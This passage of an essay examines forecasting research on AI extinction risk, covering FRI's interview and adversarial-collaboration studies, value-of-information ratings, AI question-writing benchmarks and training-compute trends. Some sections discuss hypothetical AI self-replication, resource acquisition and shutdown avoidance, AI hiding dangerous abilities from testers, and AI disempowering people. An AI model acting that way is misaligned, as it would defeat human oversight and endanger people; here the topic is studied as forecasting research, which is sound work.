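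McCaslin and colleagues tentatively suggest that governments that mostly track AI capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals as warnings of extinction. This fits the experts' interest in alignment, but it is harder to reconcile with the superforecasters ranking revenue third and with the experts' 4.19% for a question about human-level exam performance. The researchers call the expert ratings relatively weak evidence.

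The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI shut people out of money or voting than if it did not. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study found this puzzling. Such an event would suggest a more dangerous world, but it could also frighten leaders and the public into acting, and the reader saw no obvious reason to expect the first effect to be stronger.

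FRI gave three replies. First, very few experts had rated the question. Second, those experts might have thought that this kind of incident would provoke little useful reaction or would be hard to recover from. Third, when the sister project asked about escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage, the worried participants said they would become less worried, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

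The expert who proposed the incident had specified a poor response, but the written question left that out, so the people rating it had to guess what the response would be. This omission probably matters here too. The million-deaths question does include an ineffectual response, which rules out most of the reassurance that a good response would provide. This may be part of why a yes to that question would move forecasts so much.

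### How stable are the ratings?

The 3.55% for AI shutting people out of money, voting or movement comes almost entirely from one respondent, who gave the event a 0.5% chance of happening by 2030 and said that it would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That works out at 25% of the maximum VOI. It also implies that half of this person's total extinction risk comes from scenarios in which the event happens, since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%. The other seven respondents thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, but hardly updated on it, and their ratings average only about 0.5%.

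McCaslin and colleagues knew about this and deliberately kept the arithmetic mean. They argue that in a group of eight, an apparent outlier may represent a real faction in the wider population. That argument is reasonable if the outlier's opinion is settled, but two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same person's answers had produced a score of 1.8% for the identically worded question.

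Other ratings moved about as much. Every respondent gave deep-learning revenue a quick rating of zero, but it then ranked second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between a superforecaster's quick and slow ratings was only 0.03. Some of the change could reflect real learning, since the second round allowed 20 times as long, and a few questions had also changed between rounds.

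The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.99 for the later questions, largely because one respondent gave the million-deaths question an extreme rating both times. For most of the other later questions, the ratings agreed poorly. The 6.34% at the top of the ranking is therefore stable, but it mainly reflects one person's view.

The filter was no better at predicting the experts' ratings. For the 2030 questions, the rankings by the experts' stand-ins had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own ratings. The question about AI buying goods on its own, one of two drawn from the bottom half, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The experts might well have preferred some of the discarded questions to any they saw.

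After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between the average scores of any two questions in either group, so the order of the table is weak evidence of what another eight superforecasters would say. The order also changed under two other checks that limit the influence of extreme respondents. When the researchers simulated new samples from the existing answers and counted how often each question beat the others, the power-seeking question moved above the one about a million deaths. When they adjusted for how high or low each person's scores run in general, the pathogen question moved to the top of the 2030 list. The superforecasters agreed more about that question than about any other for 2030, although nobody gave it more than 5.2%.

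Larger samples would fix the noise, but VOI would still measure only how far people expect their beliefs to change. A forecaster who poorly understands how AI could cause extinction can give a useless question a high rating. She may also be wrong about how she would react to the answer. McCaslin and colleagues point out that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts of this kind. They propose returning to the participants after the 2030 questions resolve to check whether their forecasts changed as they had said they would.

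### Were the interview questions better than popular ones?

The interviews were expensive, so the researchers checked whether they produced better questions than those available for free. They collected 265 AI questions from forecasting sites, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold, and chose ten that had attracted many users. Nine of the 13 rated interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The p-value was .025, so a gap this large would be unusual if the two kinds were equally informative. Among later questions the ratio was 11, but the p-value was .10, so chance is a more plausible explanation.

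The large gap behind the nine-to-one result remains when the hundredfold update is removed. The published averages give a ratio closer to ten than nine, and it stays above six if the 3.55% is replaced with the other seven respondents' 0.5%. This is encouraging, but the result still reflects the opinions of seven or eight people.

A bigger problem is that the two sets of questions were selected differently. Most of the interview questions were filtered for high VOI, by the same superforecasters who gave the final ratings. The platform questions were chosen for popularity, and nobody searched the other 255 for informative ones. The two interview questions taken from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the popular questions. The filter cannot explain the whole gap, because the quick ratings did little to predict the slow ones for 2030. Still, the study shows only that filtered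 interview questions scored higher than popular platform questions, which is weaker evidence than a finding that interviews produce more informative questions than crowds do.

McCaslin and colleagues accept part of this. They write that forecasting sites do not try to maximise value of information (VOI), and that people often like a question because its answer matters in itself. They also favour the interviews for their subject matter. Harm from AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels in the interview set and 7% in the platform set, while alignment accounted for 20% and 12%. One member of the team compared 31 alignment ideas from the interviews with the platform questions and judged that the platforms had fully or mostly covered only two.

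### Attempts since 2024

No published study seems to have repeated the interviews with new experts and new raters. FRI did open its best questions to the public in August 2024, when McCaslin and colleagues posted a series on Metaculus. It included the ultimate question, four indicators, and four conditional pairs for forecasting the chance of extinction with and without each indicator. They had worried that complicated questions would be less fun to forecast, and the response suggests they were right. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, the public version of the question about money, voting and movement, had drawn only 16 forecasters when the community forecast was 7.9%. In the study, superforecasters had averaged 16% and experts 37%.

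The ultimate question attracted more forecasters. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), a Metaculus question, had 76, who put the probability at 2%. On a related question, 34 forecasters gave an 80% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people. Because that figure assumes the deaths occur, it is not comparable with the superforecasters' 6%, which was the chance of both the deaths and a poor response.

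McCaslin and colleagues also suggested that language models could make the method cheaper, and several groups have since tested parts of that idea. Writing resolvable questions no longer looks like the hard part. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions. They estimate that about 96% were verifiable and unambiguous, a better rate than Metaculus achieves. Good Judgment disagrees in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, predicting that superforecasters would respond to such questions with many requests for clarification. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer. Even a clear question can be uninformative about U.

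*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Karger and other FRI researchers, tested directly how informative indicators are. The researchers gave eight language models 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events, with up to ten recent news articles on each. For each market question, a model had to write one indicator question that would resolve within a given 30-day window. Another model then worked out when the indicator had resolved, and the researchers compared the average market price over the 24 hours before that moment with the average over the 24 hours after.

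A model's score is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two prices. If the market's expected rises and falls cancel out, as they should for a rational forecaster, this average estimates VOI without anyone having to state P(c) or guess what the price would have been after the other answer. The score has a great advantage over a survey because it measures how far beliefs actually moved. The superforecasters could only predict how far theirs would move.

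The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment in the window at random and 0.129 for picking the best moment with hindsight. The random baseline is above zero because some of each price move comes from unrelated news. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), so newer models would probably do better.

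Small differences in wording had large effects. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question on whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one on whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The market price moved when police arrested two people, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. Formal charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the news into account, so the second scored 0.002 bits. FRI's question-writers made the same sort of choice whenever they moved a threshold, but they had no market with which to measure its effect.

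Dai and colleagues also checked whether the indicators made forecasts more accurate. They gave three other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, and the models' average squared error on the market questions fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Researchers could not run this test with a market on extinction, because no trader would be alive to collect if extinction happened.

The conditional trees method depends on people knowing in advance what would change their minds. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether language models can predict this for their own forecasts. They had models forecast the same event many times, 9 times for each of 59 basketball games and about 30 times for each of 15 Metaculus questions. They then looked for factual points on which the forecasts disagreed and which could have changed the conclusion, and compared these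 with the points a model had named beforehand. The two lists overlapped less than they would have with randomly shuffled labels. Lists made after reading a single finished forecast were better but still missed many of the points.

The shuffling test is harsh because it compares lists written at different levels of detail, which will overlap less than shuffled ones even if the model has a fair idea of what matters. Before one basketball game, for example, a model named free-throw performance as a possible deciding factor, while the finished forecasts differed over whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in a game on March 7. For the Metaculus questions, the model also had to name its points without seeing the news that the forecasts later drew on. But for the basketball games, it had read all the scouting reports that the forecasts used, and it still did badly. Nobody has run the equivalent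 test on people, which would compare the events they name in an interview with the ones that later move their forecasts.

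## Can short-run indicators settle the disagreement about AI risk?

People who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity might still agree on what to watch for. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an eight-week adversarial collaboration between 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to settle in advance what evidence should change each side's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

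The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had taken part in the XPT and had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Moderators ran about 35 video calls, each an hour long, in which one person from each side summarised the other's view and looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each. Four questions got about an hour each.

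By the end, the median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fallen from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The debate accounts for little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they were responding to how governments and the public were reacting to AI, or were likely to react. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

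These sceptics may also have been unusually hard to persuade. They had already spent months in the XPT, where others argued the case for concern, and their risk estimates had stayed below 1%.

### The best shared crux

The question that most narrowed the disagreement between the two sides concerned METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make workable plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median concerned participant said 25% and the median sceptic 1%. If a group did reach that conclusion, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, ten times higher than if none did.

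Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of discrimination, the expected fall in disagreement from learning the answer, for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The middle pair, ranked by the share of disagreement removed, was a sceptic and a concerned participant with the aliases Blake and Yael, respectively.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
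| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move. A no would bring them closer. The geometric mean of their odds gives a compromise probability of 22% for a yes. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement then falls by 5.35%. Taking 5.35% off 22.7 points gives the published figure of 21.5. A plain average of the two possible gaps comes out slightly higher:

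0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

With unrounded inputs, the result is closer to 21.7. Either way, resolving the best shared crux should narrow the gap of almost 23 points by about one point.

Even that one-point reduction depends on using the compromise probability of a yes. With Yael's own 31.5%, Yael's two possible forecasts average out to the starting forecast of 22.9%, and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap shrinks to about 20.9 points. So Yael has no reason to expect the answer to narrow the gap, but Blake does, because Blake thinks Yael overestimates the chance of a yes and will probably end up with a lower forecast.

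Two coherent forecasters can expect a crux to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about how likely the event is. This holds whether they measure the gap in percentage points or on FRI's logarithmic scale. Riley, a concerned participant who put AI risk at 30%, gave the METR question a 55% chance of a yes, while Flint, a sceptic who put the risk at 1.1%, gave it 1%. The answer should remove 23% of their disagreement, mostly because Riley would fall to about 24% after a no.

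The expected convergence therefore comes mainly from concerned participants growing a little less worried if 2030 passes without such a finding. But if the concerned participants are right about how likely a yes is, the sceptics underestimate how much they stand to learn from the answer. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the question's value of information (VOI) for sceptics using the concerned participants' probabilities, the median rose more than a hundredfold, though from a tiny base.

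The METR question, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next best question was best for only seven. However, a yes would make three of the 11 concerned participants less worried. One of them, Ume, would lower their forecast from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a misaligned system capable of all this would be foolish to reveal it to testers, so a system that did reveal it would probably be aligned. Kim, a sceptic, would go from 0.02% to 5%, fearing a self-copying AI that nobody could hunt down.

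### Other candidates

The table compares the METR question with five others. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with each other. The last column shows the expected change in disagreement for the median pair.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk after yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk after yes / no | Disagreement |
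| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | Narrows 5.4% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | Narrows 2.1% |
| Computation needed for a top result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.3% / 0.1% | Narrows 1.4% |
| Median XPT superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | Narrows 0.6% |
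| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | No change |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Widens 10.3% |

Both sides tended to see a sudden hundredfold gain in efficiency as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. They differed over how important it was to know whether lethal technologies would exist. Many sceptics thought killing every human would be extremely hard, so learning that the means would probably exist mattered to them. The concerned side tended to assume that a superintelligent AI would find a way, and its median member would not change their forecast on learning the answer.

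Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question about superforecasters was worth 1.15% of the maximum value of information (VOI) to the median sceptic, and the question about alignment researchers was worth 2.43% to the median concerned participant. These two rankings were fairly stable when the researchers resampled the participants, but most of the sceptics' other rankings looked like noise.

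Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among their peers as a sign that persuasive new evidence had appeared, which seems right. But such a change is a poor early-warning indicator because it doesn't specify what the evidence would be. It is also of little use to people who trust different peers. One sceptic, Gus, said the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they didn't convince him now, he had little reason to follow them later.

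The answer to the alignment question would even widen the disagreement between some pairs of forecasters. Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic whose forecast is one in a billion, would not change it in either case. Since Claire is nearly sure that the researchers will not change their minds, the compromise probability puts most of the weight on the case in which Riley becomes more worried.

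Six questions were worth nothing to the median person on either side. They asked whether:

- US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- AI would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps by itself
- the US government would require testing before AI systems are deployed
- Democrats and Republicans would split sharply over whether AI is a priority
- researchers would publish four demonstrations of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as resources and survival
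- a panel of scientists from other fields would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents behave this way

More than half of the participants on each side saw little connection between near-term economic growth and catastrophe. Many also thought 4% growth would be unremarkable, and one pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. The instrumental convergence question probably did poorly because of its wording. Both sides considered the idea important, and the METR question, which tests for much the same behaviour, did well. But one participant thought published demonstrations of instrumental convergence would be easy to produce, and another called their own forecast essentially meaningless because so much depended on who judged the demonstrations.

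### Why was the effect so small?

The ceiling on updates partly explains why participants expected to move so little, since the sceptics could not coherently expect to move many percentage points. It doesn't explain why the concerned participants, who had plenty of room to move, also expected small changes. It also doesn't explain the results as a share of each person's uncertainty, where the median sceptic's highest score on any question was above the median concerned participant's. Both scores are probably too high, because picking each person's highest score from more than 30 rough forecasts also picks out their largest errors.

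2030 may also be too early to settle the disagreement, because an uneventful few years until then would fit both sides' timelines. The two sides agreed surprisingly closely about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The concerned median was 40% and the sceptical median 30%. But the concerned side gave a 35% chance of these outcomes before 2100, while the sceptics gave 7.6%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

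Waiting longer may not be enough to bring the two sides together, though the evidence is weak because FRI asked only one question that resolves after 2030. That question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptical group's was 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. The question was more informative to the concerned side than any resolving by 2030, yet it would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 5%.

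The growth question did not bring participants closer together, partly because they disagreed about what growth would mean. Ten would become more worried after a yes, eight would become less worried, and four would not change. People within the same camp also disagreed, including Vincent and Stella, who were both in the concerned group. Vincent would put the risk at 60% after a yes and 14% after a no, reasoning that AI that transforms the economy probably has much in common with AI that could destroy the world. Stella would put it at 1% after a yes and about 20% after a no. The rules excluded production by AI outside human control, so Stella took a yes to mean that humans had learned to control very powerful systems.

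Forecasts can also differ because people interpret the same question differently. Blake gave the METR question a fairly high chance of a yes but would barely react to one. Blake explained that testers might pressure a model into the behaviour and then count it as a finding. Blake would have given a far lower probability if the question had been about a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. Yael may well have had something more alarming in mind.

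A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement raised a similar problem with the shutdown test. The test might only require a system to keep spare copies running, or it might require one to break into secured computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. Better wording would remove some of this ambiguity. The ambiguity also means that a real and frightening demonstration could move sceptics like Blake much more than their answers suggest.

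Rosenberg and colleagues accept that the project may have missed the best questions, and there are signs that ten-minute forecasts were a poor way to select them. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. In the quick round, the median concerned participant would have raised their AI-risk forecast to 37% after a yes. When participants had an hour to think, the median was 17%, so a yes now lowered the forecast instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

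Participants may also be bad at predicting what will change their forecasts. The concerned side mostly expected particular AI policies to make little difference, yet several of them lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had started paying attention. Rosenberg and colleagues point out this inconsistency. It involves only a few people, but there is little other evidence on whether forecasters update as they say they will, and it suggests that some indicators affect forecasts more than their ratings imply.

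The Forecasting Research Institute argues in its summary that a single question is unlikely to settle a large disagreement, because if one could, people would already disagree less. That argument works when both sides agree on how likely the event is, but when they don't, a single answer could in principle settle nearly all of the disagreement. Better questions may therefore still exist. Researchers could look for them among events that one side expects and the other considers very unlikely, provided both would draw the same conclusion from seeing them.

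The remaining explanation is that the dispute is about worldview more than about AI. The sceptics tended to think that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction needs a long chain of things to go wrong, while the concerned side tended to think that survival needs a long chain of things to go right. In one recorded call, Wesley, a concerned participant, compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator is stuck, who is still steering and has not crashed yet but keeps going faster. Blake doubted that anyone could invent adequate safeguards in time, yet still put the risk at about one in a thousand because he thought the world too complex to follow any particular story of disaster. Wesley could not see why complexity should favour survival, and said that forecasts could not resolve most of their disagreements.

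Simple misunderstanding seems less likely to be the cause. In a survey after the project, each side gave a recognisable but incomplete account of the other's main arguments. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed, for example, that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned side's list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If the two sides start from different views on this point, the sceptics may have understood the concerned side's individual arguments better than the assumption behind them.

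Other readers questioned whether "worldview" was the right word. Rosenberg and colleagues had found the concerned side more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader replied that this reflects a general difference in outlook only if these people reason the same way about other subjects, and that doing so only for AI could be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side.

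FRI has proposed checking whether the same difference in worldview shows up in debates about other topics, and whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. Without such tests, the main evidence that worldviews explain the disagreement is that the other explanations leave so much of it unexplained.

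## What does the growth of training compute tell a forecaster about AI risk?

Training compute has an unusually long and regular record. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimates that the compute used to train them has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more. But forecasters have hardly rated it as an indicator of extinction risk. FRI's interview study dropped its only question about the size of training runs after one-minute ratings, and its superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing from a question about legal limits on computing capacity. Without good ratings, a forecaster has to judge the indicator's value from how compute connects to risk and how well people have forecast compute.

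### How large are the largest runs?

Developers rarely publish the figure, so outsiders work it out. If they know the size of a language model and of its training data, they can use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads during training. If outsiders know only about the hardware, they multiply instead:

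training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Outsiders often have to guess both the utilisation and the length of the training run, so an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

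Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold over the period. Training costs have risen more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 each year. The difference implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 1.49 for AI chips.

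In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have been near 2.5 × 10²⁷ by then. Either growth had slowed or, as seems more likely, developers had completed larger runs whose compute outsiders could not confirm. One outside guess, inferred from Anthropic's total computing power, puts its Claude Mythos model at around 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody outside the company can check it. A growth rate fitted to six years of data changes little when the latest year is missing, so a forecaster who looks only at the rate could overlook a real slowdown.

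### From compute to extinction

A large training run should raise a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk only if three things are true. More computation must produce a more capable model. A more capable model must mean that transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is coming sooner. And an earlier arrival must be more dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the evidence can disappear along the way. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. She puts the risk of extinction at 6% if it does and at 2% if it arrives later or never:

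P(U) = 0.30 × 6% + 0.70 × 2% = 3.2%

A surprisingly large run then persuades her that the chance of arrival by 2035 is 45%:

P(U|c) = 0.45 × 6% + 0.55 × 2% = 3.8%

She has changed her mind a lot about the date, but her relative risk is only 1.2. Even if she became certain that transformative AI would arrive by 2035, her forecast would rise only to 6%. This assumes that the run affects her forecast only by changing her view of the date.

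A large training run can also be a reason to expect transformative AI later. Suppose the largest run used ten times as much computation as a forecaster expected, but tests show that the model is only as capable as she expected. Capability then takes more computation than she thought, and she should probably move her forecast to a later date. The size of a run is most useful as a warning before anyone has tested the model. Once she has good test results, they are a better guide to what the model can do, and the compute figure mainly shows how efficiently the developer achieved it.

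How the arrival date of transformative AI affects the risk is also uncertain. An early arrival leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. But if it arrives late, there may be far more chips to run copies of it, so a breakthrough could take effect more suddenly. A sceptic who thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone, whenever it arrives, will learn little from compute growth. The two sides in FRI's adversarial collaboration largely agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100 but still disagreed enormously about the risk of extinction.

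### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to use compute to forecast when transformative AI will arrive is the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She first asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Since nobody knew, she used comparisons from biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest was the computation all animal nervous systems performed during evolution, roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. Several estimates for training a neural network about the size of a brain fell in between. She adjusted these figures, weighted them by plausibility and combined them into a probability distribution.

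Her model then lowered the requirement year by year to allow for better algorithms. It also projected how much computation a developer could afford as budgets grew and chips became cheaper:

P(affordable by year t) = P(FLOP required in year t ≤ dollars spent in year t × FLOP per dollar in year t)

For 2030 the answer was about 8%.

According to Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the Bio Anchors report was right about a great deal, including the value of making models larger and the AI boom that followed. That supports the general link between compute and capability, but it is much weaker evidence of how much computation transformative AI needs, which was the most uncertain input to the Bio Anchors model.

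The human-lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the same compute figure is compatible with almost any date for transformative AI. Grok 4 used about 500 times the raw human-lifetime figure, so a forecaster relying only on that anchor would have expected transformative AI by now. The evolution anchor implies a date no earlier than the mid-2040s, even if training runs somehow kept growing fivefold every year.

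Critics also pointed out that nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, and that there is little reason to think worms' nervous systems determine how hard it is to build an intelligent machine. Defenders replied that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and that the result barely changes if only the plausible brain-based estimate is kept. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but the whole forecast then depends on the assumption that brain size is the right comparison, and averaging in other anchors cannot provide evidence for that.

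The model mostly leaves out the later steps in the chain. A developer who can afford enough computation still has to find a training method that works, and someone then has to deploy the system. The model also ends at the arrival of transformative AI, so a forecaster who wants a probability of extinction has to estimate separately how likely transformative AI is to cause it.

### Forecasts of compute

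Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the largest amount of computation used in any AI training run. The question was part of a tournament built on measures from the statistics site Our World in Data, with forecasts for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Nearly 20 professional forecasters, chosen from the most accurate 2% on the platform, took part alongside a larger public group. At least ten professionals answered each of their questions, including the one on compute.

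| Year | Professionals' median (FLOP) | Public forecast (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) |
| 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |

Both groups' forecasts were much too low. The professionals expected compute to double about every ten months for at least the next few years, which was too slow, but most of their error had appeared by the end of 2023, when their forecast was too low by a factor of about eight. Two years later it was too low by a factor of 17. The biggest thing they missed was a jump in compute that was about to happen when they made their forecasts, before GPT-4 was released. They thought it likely but not certain that someone would soon release a model larger than Google's Minerva.

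With training compute doubling every ten months, the professionals' forecast would not have reached Grok 4's level until spring 2029, almost four years after its release. Someone who thought transformative AI required 10³⁰ FLOP could have moved her expected arrival date from 2038, at the forecasters' pace, to 2030, at Epoch AI's. How much that eight-year shift changes her estimate of extinction risk still depends on her views about the other links between compute and extinction.

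Forecasters predicted training cost better than training compute in at least one case. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, the median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run was $128 million. The answer was $178 million, which fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution ($60 million to $214 million). Cost is probably easier to forecast because it grows more slowly than compute, but it is a worse measure of capability because the same money buys more computation each year.

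The XPT also asked how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. A separate question asked for the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the median superforecaster's answers for 2024 with Cotra's inputs for 2025. The comparison is useful because it shows what short-run forecasts would imply for the arrival of transformative AI. But when costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year, a one-year mismatch can make two people who agree appear to differ by that factor.

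### Is compute becoming less informative?

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. For models without reasoning, the figure is 6 points a year. Growth in training compute has not sped up comparably, so a forecaster who tracked only compute would have missed a large change in the speed of progress.

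Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training process rewards the successful ones. Developers can therefore improve a model without a much larger initial training run, either by using more reinforcement learning or by letting the model do more computation each time someone uses it.

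Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than twice GPT-4's but less than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier that year and trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who ranked the three models' capabilities by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Estimates for GPT-5's reinforcement learning alone range from 2 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is unclear whether this stage was a minor addition or used more compute than the rest of the training.

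Some of the recent speedup in AI progress may be temporary. Reinforcement learning could grow very quickly because it started as a small share of training compute, often 1% to 10% in early 2025. Once it takes up a large share, it cannot grow much faster than total compute, and the old relationship between compute and progress may partly return. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures do not yet show a return to the slower pace.

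The computation used to run a model is a more lasting difficulty. A trained model can solve harder problems when it runs for longer or when many copies work together, so training compute alone no longer determines how capable it is. Training compute may still help predict how much the extra computation will achieve.

Secrecy also makes forecasting questions harder to settle. Dror Poleg, who charts the largest run in Epoch AI's data month by month, warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may change. FRI's interview study dropped a question about whether the most expensive training run would reach 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2030. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that threshold in early 2027. Forecasters would therefore learn little from a yes, because nearly everyone should expect it. They should be surprised if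 the question resolved no, but that might mean only that nobody could estimate the size of the run.

Growth in compute may also slow for reasons that have little to do with danger. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs make little economic sense. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute could grow by 3 to 3.6 times a year instead of 5, depending on how much of past growth came from longer runs, unless developers use more chips to compensate.

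The supply of chips also limits the growth of training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, half as fast as the largest training runs. Longer runs account for some of the difference. Developers must make up the rest by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips or devoting more of their own to a single run. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, but that their growth will depend more closely on total chip production once they hold a much larger share. Forecasters can anticipate the resulting slowdown in training compute, so they should already have allowed for some of it and should not treat it as a surprise.

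### The case for compute

Despite these serious problems, compute has advantages over capability tests. It has no maximum score, and researchers can use it to compare a model from 2010 with one from 2026. Forecasters can also predict it from plans for data centres, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and is hard to conceal. Epoch AI puts the largest known one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

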